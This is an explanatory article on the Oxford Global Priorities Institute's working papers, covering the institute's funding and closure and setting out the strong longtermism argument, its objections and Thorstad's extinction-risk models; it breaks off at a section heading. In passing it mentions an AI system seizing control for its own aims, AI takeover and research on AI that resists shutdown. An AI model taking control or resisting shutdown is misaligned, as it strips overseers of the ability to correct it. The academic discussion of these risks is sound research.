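# The Global Priorities Institute's working papers, 2019–2025, and their influence

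## The institute, its working papers and its closure

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how people with limited money and time can do the most good. It opened in 2018 inside the Faculty of Philosophy, worked closely with the Department of Economics, and closed at the end of July 2025. It published about 110 working papers, which are draft research articles that an institute releases before, or instead of, publishing them in a journal. Many are about whether people can influence the far future, and whether it should outweigh the present in their decisions. The later papers are increasingly about artificial intelligence.

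When the University of Oxford announced the institute's opening, it named the philosopher Hilary Greaves as director, with posts for two more philosophers, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. Three donors provided the initial funding. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, gave over £2 million. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured the core academic posts, and the investor Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million. By late 2021 GPI had fifteen full-time researchers.

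After earlier support in August 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the institute £2,065,000 (about $2.5 million) for running costs. It made two more grants, together worth £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million), after support in February 2023. It listed these grants under its work on global catastrophic risks, which suggests that it hoped a philosophy institute would contribute to that work.

### Why it wanted an academic field

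GPI's strategy was to reach donors and governments through universities, by getting papers into good journals. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) observed that few people or institutions choose among their options by asking which would do the most impartial good. The exception was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of helping others. Open Philanthropy alone had made more than 500 grants since 2012, worth over $500 million. 80,000 Hours, a careers service in the same movement, had tracked thousands of people who changed their career plans on its advice. The movement's ideas were already guiding large donations and many people's careers, but were "not yet mainstream in academic circles". Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues attributed this to a lack of rigorous foundational research,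 and held that the wider world would not adopt this way of setting priorities until a broad base of such research existed.

Three concepts run through nearly everything the institute published.

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose a charity can either save ten people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 2,000. The gamble has an expected value of twenty lives, twice that of the safe option, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

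Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if humanity never recovered.

Longtermism, as Greaves and colleagues defined it in 2019, is the view that some actions are better than others mainly because of their effects on the very long-term future. They based it on two premises: all the consequences of an action count, including the indirect ones, and a given harm or benefit counts equally whenever and wherever it occurs. Neither premise sounds extreme, but if the future might last for millions of years, together they imply that effects on people alive today are a small part of the total.

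The agenda contrasted this with the view of mainstream economists, who mostly treat the far future as too hard to improve directly and recommend economic growth instead. It also listed questions that challenged its own position, including whether humanity's continued existence might have negative expected value and whether deliberate efforts to improve the very long run are intractable. Some GPI staff later pressed questions of this kind quite hard.

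### What the series contains

The institute began posting working papers on its website in September 2019 and had posted thirteen by that December, according to the *Update on the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) activities*. Its list, *All GPI working papers*, eventually had 111 entries. Two of those are later versions of earlier papers, so the list contains 109 distinct papers. It omits at least one late paper, a 2025 paper by Elliott Thornley on designing AI systems that do not resist shutdown.

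The list gives no dates, but it runs from newest to oldest, and *History of GPI*, the page the Global Priorities Institute left behind when it closed, dates many of the papers. By a rough sorting, about forty entries date from 2019–2021, about twenty from 2022, close to fifty from 2023 and 2024, and four from 2025. Some papers would fit in more than one row of the table below.

| Subject | 2019–2022 | 2023–2025 | Total |
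|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism, extinction, population ethics, discounting | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Decisions under uncertainty, including moral uncertainty | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| AI, consciousness and digital minds | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Politics, giving, evidence and psychology | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| All entries | 59 | 52 | 111 |

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Discounting means giving future benefits less weight than present ones.

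People outside GPI wrote much of the series. The list names about 90 people, and about 68 of them never appear on it with a GPI affiliation. About 42 of the 111 entries name nobody who was at GPI at the time, though a few of these include a GPI co-author under "et al." and others come from former staff. David Thorstad, for example, was at Vanderbilt University when he wrote his last contribution. People at GPI wrote far more papers each, and Mogensen's name appears on nineteen entries.

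About 55 of the 109 distinct papers had been published in or accepted by a journal by the time GPI closed, some under new titles. Eight more had gone into edited books and one into a conference. That is a respectable record for work on questions that many academics regarded as eccentric, but the total somewhat overstates GPI's own contribution. Its three most prestigious economics placements, in *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, were papers by Maya Eden, Charles Jones and Bård Harstad, who all held posts elsewhere and would probably have published there without GPI. The philosophy papers are better evidence of what GPI achieved, because its own researchers placed work from the series in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the most selective journals in the discipline.

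The series' central paper, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" by Greaves and MacAskill, came out in 2025 in an edited volume rather than a journal. Greaves edited the volume, *Essays on Longtermism*, with two other GPI researchers, Thorstad and Jacob Barrett. Thorstad's critiques of the standard arguments about existential risk appeared in the journals *Ethics* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. This difference doesn't show who was right, since authors choose where to send their work, but the critics did rather well if journal acceptance is taken as a mark of quality.

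Publication was also slow, so people had to read the working papers for years at a time. Teruji Thomas's paper on whether we have reason to create good lives, or only to avoid creating bad ones, was among the first in the series in 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2023.

### From longtermism to AI and digital minds

In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) put cause prioritisation, the comparison of whole problems such as global poverty and pandemics, first among three broad areas. By February 2019 the agenda opened with the longtermism paradigm instead, which GPI expected to remain its main focus for at least two years. The next version, from October 2020, also opened with longtermism (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*).

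Greaves stepped down as director in 2022. Eva Vivalt, an economist known for work on how poorly the results of development programmes carry over from one place to another, succeeded her. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt said she wanted more empirical research, a wider network of economists and an expansion into psychology. She was more cautious about AI, saying that the existing teams were looking into whether they had anything useful to add.

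The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has four parts, and longtermism as a specific thesis now takes up only a subsection. One part covers the long-term future. Another, on mind and value, concerns which mental capacities give a being moral standing and which beings have them. The candidates include animals and "digital minds", AI systems that might be conscious or might matter morally for some other reason. A third part covers the risks and opportunities of AI, from human extinction to persistent dystopia, and the last covers general problems in ethics and decision theory.

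A footnote explains that GPI dropped the heading "the longtermism paradigm" because it was confusing to use the name of a particular view for a whole field of research. The revised section keeps most of the old questions, so the change was not a rejection of longtermism. The agenda also disclaims any collective position and reports considerable disagreement inside the institute. The institute's new direction predated the agenda. Of the 52 entries from 2023 onwards, 16 concern AI, consciousness or digital minds, compared with 3 of the 59 before, and many of those 16 came out before the agenda did. In the discussion under *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (2024), GPI's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vivalt said that hires GPI had already made had naturally driven the agenda, and that its main purpose was to guide researchers elsewhere.

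### Closure, and where the people and money went

In the same discussion, on 1 December 2024, Vivalt said she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI who wrote on AI takeover, would be acting director. A reader had asked how a broader agenda fitted with what looked like a shrinking budget. Vivalt conceded that funding was "not as free as it was previously" but called the reader's picture misleading. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, and that GPI had skipped that year's student fellowship mainly because it took up a lot of researchers' time. She also saw the spread of this research to other universities as a sign of its maturity.

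GPI closed eight months later. Its closing page gives the date but no reason, and searches elsewhere have found none. Funding was tighter in its last year and the institute lost a director, but nobody involved has publicly connected either with the closure, and doing so here would be guesswork.

Part of the programme has since moved to London. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported in October that the London School of Economics (LSE) had received $5.3 million for a new Global Priorities Research Group, led by Mogensen and Thomas. Good Ventures, the foundation that had long supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away, funded the group. The sum is slightly less than the later Open Philanthropy grants to GPI described above. The group focuses mainly on philosophical research on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial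 Revolution did. It will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings, along with basic questions about value and rational choice.

The group is starting small. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertises two four-year postdoctoral posts, ideally starting in September 2027. It describes the ability to work on transformative AI as "desirable but not essential", so the emphasis on AI leaves room for the older questions. The group's first workshop is due on 16–17 December 2026. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists Greaves among the speakers, as well as Christian Tarsney, who wrote some of GPI's main papers on how far we can predict our effects on the distant future.

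Tarsney had left GPI for the University of Texas at Austin and is now at the University of Toronto, where he is on the core team of the Artificial Consciousness Initiative. Weinberg also reported that the initiative runs on a large grant from Longview Philanthropy. The initiative's director, Andrew Y. Lee, contributed a paper on consciousness to GPI's series. Vivalt is also at Toronto, and had taken leave from it to run GPI. The closing page lists no next post for Bales, Thornley, Bradford Saad, who worked on digital minds, or Philip Trammell, who worked on the economics of growth and of patient giving.

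### How to judge a paper's influence

GPI found its own influence hard to measure. In 2021 it relied on crude counts of published papers, and a project to design a better measure stalled when the research manager resigned. Several kinds of evidence could still indicate its influence, though some are much stronger than others.

Acceptance by a journal shows that a few specialists thought an argument worth publishing, but it is no evidence that anyone changed their mind. Later work is better evidence of influence if it engages with the paper, for example by extending its model or disputing a premise, rather than just citing it in a long list. Such evidence is more limited when the later work comes from the same institute, as with Mogensen's published reply to his colleague MacAskill on whether we live at an unusually influential time.

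Use in a working model is rarer and counts for more. If a grantmaker or researcher uses a paper's formula to rank projects, the paper could affect which ones get funded. However, funders seldom publish these calculations in enough detail for an outsider to check.

Evidence of influence on policy is easy to overrate. *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* is a submission to a United Nations process that Saad wrote with help from Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University. It shows that people at GPI tried to advise the UN. To show that they influenced it, one would need to find a passage in the UN's own text that changed because of the submission.

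GPI's most lasting influence may be on people's careers, which is also the hardest influence to credit to any single paper. GPI reports on its closing page that its training programme for economists who had not yet begun a doctorate produced fourteen placements at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and MIT. The economists it admitted were probably already strong candidates for those universities.

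## The argument for strong longtermism and the objections to it

In GPI's central paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill considered how a society should spend its resources, which cause a donor should support and which career a graduate should choose. They took these to be the most important decisions people face today, and argued that effects a century or more away matter most in all of them. They thought this was false of some other decisions.

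Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in those important decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the matching claim about what people ought to choose, rather than how good the options are. Under both versions, options are judged on the information available at the time of the choice, not on how things turn out.

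The axiological claim rests on a condition that Greaves and MacAskill call the benefit ratio. It requires the largest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future to be many times the largest available near-future benefit. If the far-future benefit is worth 10 and the near-future benefit is worth 1, the best option overall must be worth at least 10, since an option worth that much is available. At most 1 of that can come from the near future, so at least 9 must come from the far future, which is nine-tenths of the largest far-future benefit.

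So the argument needs an upper bound on near-future benefits and a lower bound on far-future ones. For the upper bound, Greaves and MacAskill used insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They conceded that something more speculative might do better, and they left out charities for farm animals.

### How many people are still to come

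If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, with about ten billion lives per century, there will be about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future people. If humanity settles the solar system, the figure is about 10^27, and if digital minds fill the Milky Way, about 10^45.

These scenarios differ so much in size that the largest one a person takes at all seriously dominates the expected total. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to that total. Greaves and MacAskill used a main estimate of 10^24 future lives, which they considered cautious. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they added a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which assumes zero credence in space settlement and digital minds.

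They also assumed that a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives, an assumption they called nearly essential. At a discount rate of 1% a year, everything after the first century makes up little more than a third of the future's value, even if the future is endless and constant in size. Most moral philosophers reject discounting well-being in this way, but in a survey the paper cites, only 38% of specialist economists endorsed a rate at or near zero.

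### What $100 buys

The future's size matters to a donor's choice only if the donor can affect what happens in it. The effects of most actions may fade, or become so unpredictable that they no longer favour one option over another. Greaves and MacAskill called this the washing-out hypothesis. They found exceptions involving persistent states, such as extinction, which the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it has entered them. If money spent now makes the world more likely to end up in a good persistent state rather than a bad one, the effects of that spending can last as long as the state does.

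Asteroid detection is the clearest example of the arithmetic. The paper puts the chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across will hit Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million. It assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding all the remaining asteroids of that size would then reduce extinction risk by about 3 in a trillion, at a cost of at most $1.2 billion. Each $100 buys one twelve-millionth of that reduction. Multiplying that by 10^24 future lives gives about 300,000 lives saved, in expectation, per $100.

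Greaves and MacAskill made similar calculations for pandemics and AI. The table shows the lives saved, or the equivalent in value, per $100.

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
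| Bednets, near-future benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI is the only one of the three that beats bednets in every column, but it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence existed. They assumed a 0.1% chance over the coming century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, well below the 1–10% typical of expert judgement. They then estimated, without giving a source, that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. Anyone who gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds is therefore relying on two guesses about AI. Even so, the product of those guesses would have to be 4,000 times too high for bednets to match AI.

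The AI example also makes the argument less dependent on a disputed question in population ethics. On "person-affecting" views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction is not worse for people who are never born. Greaves and MacAskill described two other ways AI could go wrong. An AI system far more capable than humans could take control in pursuit of its own aims, or a dictator could use such a system to make a regime permanent. Large populations, perhaps mostly of digital minds, might exist in either case, and their lives could go well or badly. Improving those lives matters on most views, including some on which extinction is no great loss.

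Greaves and MacAskill argued that even if none of these projects does more good than bednets today, a donor could pay for research into better projects or invest the money until one turns up. To defeat the argument on grounds of intractability, a critic would have to be nearly certain that no good option exists now, will exist later or could be found by looking. However, research of this kind achieves nothing unless later funders act on it.

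### How the paper changed

The September 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* considered a donor, Shivani, with $10,000 to give away. It assumed a quadrillion (10^15) future people and calculated that giving the money to AI safety would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives, while spending it on bednets would save about three. It applied the thesis to "a wide class of decision situations", whereas the 2021 version refers to the most important ones.

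In the earlier version, Greaves and MacAskill also wrote that people could "often simply ignore" the first 100 or even 1,000 years when comparing actions, and use short-run effects as little more than tie-breakers. The blogger vmasrani, in *Against longtermism*, took this as advice to ignore the consequences of one's actions over the next several centuries, but Greaves and MacAskill meant it as a shortcut for finding the best option. They kept the shortcut in the 2021 version, in milder words, and added that near-future benefits are not small in any absolute sense.

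They also changed their view of the argument's weak points. In 2019 they thought the most serious objection was washing out. In 2021 the weak points they listed were the cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness and the reliance on tiny probabilities. The chapter in the 2025 Oxford volume put the argument in a peer-reviewed publication but did not take it in a new direction. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, classed the chapter as an updated version of ideas already in print.

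### Whether anyone can predict the effects

Tarsney modelled the worry about washing out in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). He compared two ways of spending $1 million. One was public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other was work to prevent an existential catastrophe, and he deliberately made its effect small. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. If all that work could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, the million dollars would raise it by 2 in 100 trillion.

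A successful project may not make a permanent difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation it saved, or a new civilisation could arise where the old one would have died out. After either event, the original spending makes no further difference. Tarsney gave such events a constant yearly probability, starting a thousand years from now.

The result depends heavily on whether humanity settles other stars, as Thornley explained in *Summary: The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. If it does, value grows with the cube of time as settlers spread in all directions. Preventing catastrophe is then the better option if the yearly probability of a later event cancelling the benefit is below 0.0135%, or about 1.3% a century, and Tarsney thought the true figure was probably lower. If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold falls to about 1 in 800,000 a century, and he doubted that any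 civilisation would be that safe.

However, the Earthbound result is very sensitive to two of his cautious inputs. If the money reduces risk by 1 in 10 billion and the future civilisation holds a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the threshold rises to 0.6% a year, or about 45% a century. Neither change is outlandish, so the model is more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for reaching a conclusion.

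Forecasting data can't settle the inputs to Tarsney's model. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. Nobody has a set of checkable forecasts for more than a century ahead.

Cluelessness is a deeper problem than poor forecasting, because a person may have no adequate basis for assigning probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill dealt first with an easy kind, in which the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. A shopping trip may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but those effects are as likely to be good as bad. They argued that work on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

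Greaves and MacAskill also considered would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and would never have thought of bringing forward the scientific revolution. People today are probably missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill replied that people can include a catch-all possibility for everything they haven't thought of, and still choose rationally among the options they know. This answers the objection that choosing in such ignorance is irrational, but it doesn't do much to show that today's favoured projects will look any better in 800 years.

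Mogensen made the problem harder in "Maximal Cluelessness", another paper in the series. He supposed that the evidence about long-run effects supports only a range of probabilities, and that a person may choose any option unless some rival is better on every probability in the range. Long-run effects are so large and uncertain that almost no option is better than another on every probability. Mogensen argued that on these assumptions we can't even show that a donor should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. His argument is as much a problem for ordinary effective altruism as for longtermism.

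Greaves and MacAskill replied that no reasonable range is wide enough to change their conclusion. For AI spending to do worse than bednets, one might have to combine the restricted estimate of future lives with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, and suppose that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. They thought this combination unreasonable, but admitted that the case for leaving it out of a range was less clear than the case for rejecting it as a single best guess. The reply also assumes that AI spending helps on balance. If the range includes probabilities on which the spending does net harm, making the benefits larger doesn't answer the objection.

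Thorstad's "The Scope of Longtermism" questioned how many good cases for longtermism there are, without disputing the strongest ones. He argued that options with very large expected long-run benefits are rare, because the probability of a large effect usually falls quickly with its size and possible good and bad effects tend to offset each other. A funder restricted to one cause may have no such option, and someone who has one may not know of it. Greaves herself later treated scope as an open question. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), she and Tarsney observed that the standard case covers only a few risks and choices, and asked how far it extends to other projects, other decisions and larger shares of society's resources.

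### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Tarsney's model strongly favours longtermism once it allows for uncertainty, but the result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous value. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the model with space settlement. Within that model, they give a 1 in 1,000 chance to a very safe future and a 1 in a million chance to structures around the average star supporting 10^25 lives at a time. The expected value of preventing catastrophe is then over a hundred billion times that of the health programmes. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which all three assumptions hold, which has a probability of about one in a trillion.

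Many people are unwilling to base decisions on very small chances. Greaves and MacAskill gave the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Fanaticism is the view that, however small the chance of success, such a gamble is better than the sure thing if the prize is large enough.

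It is hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous prize to a certain benefit. In another GPI working paper, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Suppose each step cuts the chance of winning by 1% and multiplies the prize by ten. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them the chance is down to one in a trillion. Someone who rejects the last gamble has two options, both unattractive. They can hold that at some step no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance, or they can deny that if each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

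Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" went further and defended the fanatical verdict. He argued that people who reject it must either treat gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. Their choices may also have to depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. These are serious problems for people who reject fanaticism, but since every theory has some ugly consequence, they don't make it obvious that we should accept fanaticism.

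The charge of fanaticism may not apply to a whole society. Greaves and MacAskill pointed out that cyclists wear helmets against a risk of death of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride, which isn't considered fanatical. By their paper's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. But at the same rate, a donor giving $10,000 would have only a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference, and few ordinary precautions are taken for so small a chance.

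Others have therefore treated longtermism as a view about what governments should do. In *Evaluating strong longtermism*, Heikkinen (2022) recommended tail discounting, which ignores the most extreme outcomes when they are improbable enough. Heikkinen concluded that strong longtermism correctly describes what states should do but is a poor guide to private morality. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) likewise suggested that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

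### From what is best to what people ought to do

Most people think that morality sometimes permits or requires them to do less than the best. They may spend money on their own children, for example, and must not kill one person to save two. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill moved from what is best to what people ought to do by adding the premise that such permissions and prohibitions tend to give way when the stakes are very high. They pointed to Britain in the Second World War, when people had to accept sacrifices that nobody could demand in peacetime.

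Mogensen rejected this premise, the "stakes principle", in "Staking Our Future", also from 2019. He noted that policies affecting the distant future also change who will live in it. People living under the worse of two policies can't complain that it made them worse off if they wouldn't have existed under the better one. An outcome may therefore be much better without anyone having a claim to it, and it is doubtful that value of this kind overrides permissions as a wartime emergency does.

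By 2021 the premise was narrower, applying only where the stakes are very high, no serious prohibition is involved and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Greaves and MacAskill thought that choosing between charities met these conditions, since the donor has already decided to give the money away. They answered the objection about changing identities by arguing that climate policy also changes who is born, yet governments plainly ought to act on climate change.

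Another objection is that many small claims don't add up to outweigh a large one. The 2019 paper compared saving Alice for certain with saving one person chosen by lottery from a million others. On some moral theories the rescuer should save Alice, because each of the others has only a one-in-a-million chance of being helped. Emma Curran applied this reasoning to longtermism in the Oxford volume. Each future person has only a minute chance of benefiting from a given project, while some near-term projects offer large benefits to identifiable people.

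Greaves and MacAskill answered that voting, protesting and fighting in a just war are sometimes obligatory, even though they also bring each beneficiary only a tiny expected gain. They conceded in a footnote that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. This is a large concession because donors often face that choice. The deontic thesis is considerably less secure than the axiological one.

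### The case from people alive now

Carl Shulman and Thornley supported some of the same policies without making the far future decisive. In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", they warned that the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and that a government that followed it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

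Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures imply that spending $1 billion reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about a third as much. But American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million for each death prevented, and even if they counted only the country's 340 million or so residents, AI safety would cost about $300,000 per life saved. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, the worldwide cost would fall to $1,250 per life, and AI safety would be cheaper than bednets even without counting future generations.

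This depends on the catastrophe coming soon enough to kill people alive today. The nearer and more likely someone thinks the catastrophe is, the less they need longtermism to justify working to prevent it. A commenter on the forum review similarly argued that the old worry about AI as a second intelligent species is a reason to act only because such AI is plausibly close and its development is poorly understood.

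### Who took up the argument

PhilPapers, an index of philosophy research, calls the paper and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) the canonical defences of longtermism. The book reached a far wider public, with a *Time* cover at its launch, but defended the weaker claim that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, not that it matters most. It recommended reducing the risk of extinction and strengthening liberal institutions so that moral views can keep developing. Reich and Manuali reviewed the book critically in *The Long Long Long Run*, asking whether philosophers should be salespeople who tone down an argument to make it palatable.

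*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) also opens with the weaker claim. It collects 30 chapters by supporters and critics in 608 open-access pages. The editors helped run an *Essays on Longtermism Competition* on the EA Forum to encourage responses. In the book's sharpest review, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, a sympathiser looked for chapters that should change what a longtermist organisation does and found very few. The reviewer's preferred explanation was that such books exist to make a subject academically respectable. GPI had set out to do that, so the complaint is partly evidence that it succeeded.

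The same review listed the original idea of longtermism and more recent work on "better futures" among the insights that had changed what people do. The phrase "better futures" comes from MacAskill's current research at Forethought, an organisation in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They asked governments to prepare for AI takeover, but also for extreme concentrations of power, the moral status of digital minds and competition for resources in space. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, from the same year, argue that improving the future if humanity survives may matter at least as much as making survival more likely.

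## Whether high extinction risk makes reducing it more valuable

Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of extinction risk usually make reducing that risk less valuable, even though they seem to make it more important. This matters for the standard case for strong longtermism, which relies heavily on preventing extinction, because many people who make that case also think extinction is quite likely. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by that date.

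Thorstad called the view that existential risk this century is very high, for example 20%, existential risk pessimism. The astronomical value thesis holds that the best ways of reducing existential risk today are astronomically valuable. Thorstad argued that pessimists can defend this thesis only by assuming that the risk will soon fall by a very large amount. He accepted expected value reasoning and the full moral importance of future people, so his argument should concern even people with no worries about fanaticism or population ethics.

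### The simple model

Thorstad started from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has value v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

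If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the project is:

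f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% per century, a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 2% per century, the same project adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries. The project is worth 0.1v in both cases, where v is the value of one century, and even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than v.

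If a century contains ten billion lives, 0.1v is still equivalent to a billion of them. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety spending cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000. If total risk were 20% in every century, that cut would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. Neither paper makes this calculation. On it, AI safety spending would still do twice as much good as bednets, but far less than the trillion lives per $100 in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. Only 0.04 of the 0.05 lives would come after this century, too few to meet the benefit ratio that strong longtermism requires.

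A high extinction risk does make reducing it more valuable for people alive today. In the simple model, a fifth of the project's benefit falls within this century if the risk is 20%, and a fiftieth if it is 2%. Thorstad's result therefore doesn't count against the ordinary cost-benefit case that Shulman and Thornley made.

### What changes when the assumptions change

Comparing equal cuts in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further, though a pessimist might prefer this comparison on the grounds that halving a large risk is harder than halving a small one. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. However, the comparison takes the size of the cut as given, and a neglected 20% risk may be much easier to reduce by 0.1 points than a 0.2% risk.

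Future centuries may also be worth more than this one, if more people are alive or their lives are better. Thorstad tried several rates of growth in value. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one if growth is linear, a hundred times as much if it is quadratic, and a thousand times as much if it is cubic, as in Tarsney's model of space settlement. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

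| Growth in value | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure, but far more when risk is low than when it is high, because at 20% risk humanity is unlikely to last long enough to see much of that growth.

A project might instead reduce risk in every future century. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. Thorstad doubted that anything people set up today would still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

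### The time of perils

Pessimists have one option left for defending the high value of reducing existential risk. They can argue that today's danger is temporary, and that before long the risk will drop almost to nothing and remain there. This is the time of perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the phrase. He thought that technology gives civilisations the power to destroy themselves, and that those who learn to control that power survive the dangerous period.

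Suppose the peril lasts N centuries, counting this one, with risk r in each, and the risk is q in every century after that. By the same reasoning as before, a safe future is worth S = v(1 − q)/q once humanity reaches it. A project that cuts only this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the peril, which can never exceed f × v. The part after it is the benefit once the peril ends, which equals the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

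Suppose r is 20%, f is 10%, the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%. The project adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next. The chance of reaching a future worth 9,999v therefore rises by 1.6 percentage points, which is worth about 160v. The benefit during the peril adds only 0.036v. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

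| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

The results match Thorstad's table, although a sentence in his paper mistakenly gives the later risk in the 160v case as 0.1%. A large benefit requires both a short peril and a very low later risk. If the peril lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period, so its safety hardly matters. If the later risk is 1%, the safe period lasts only about a hundred centuries on average.

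### Why would the risk fall?

Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Thorstad considered three reasons to expect it to fall instead.

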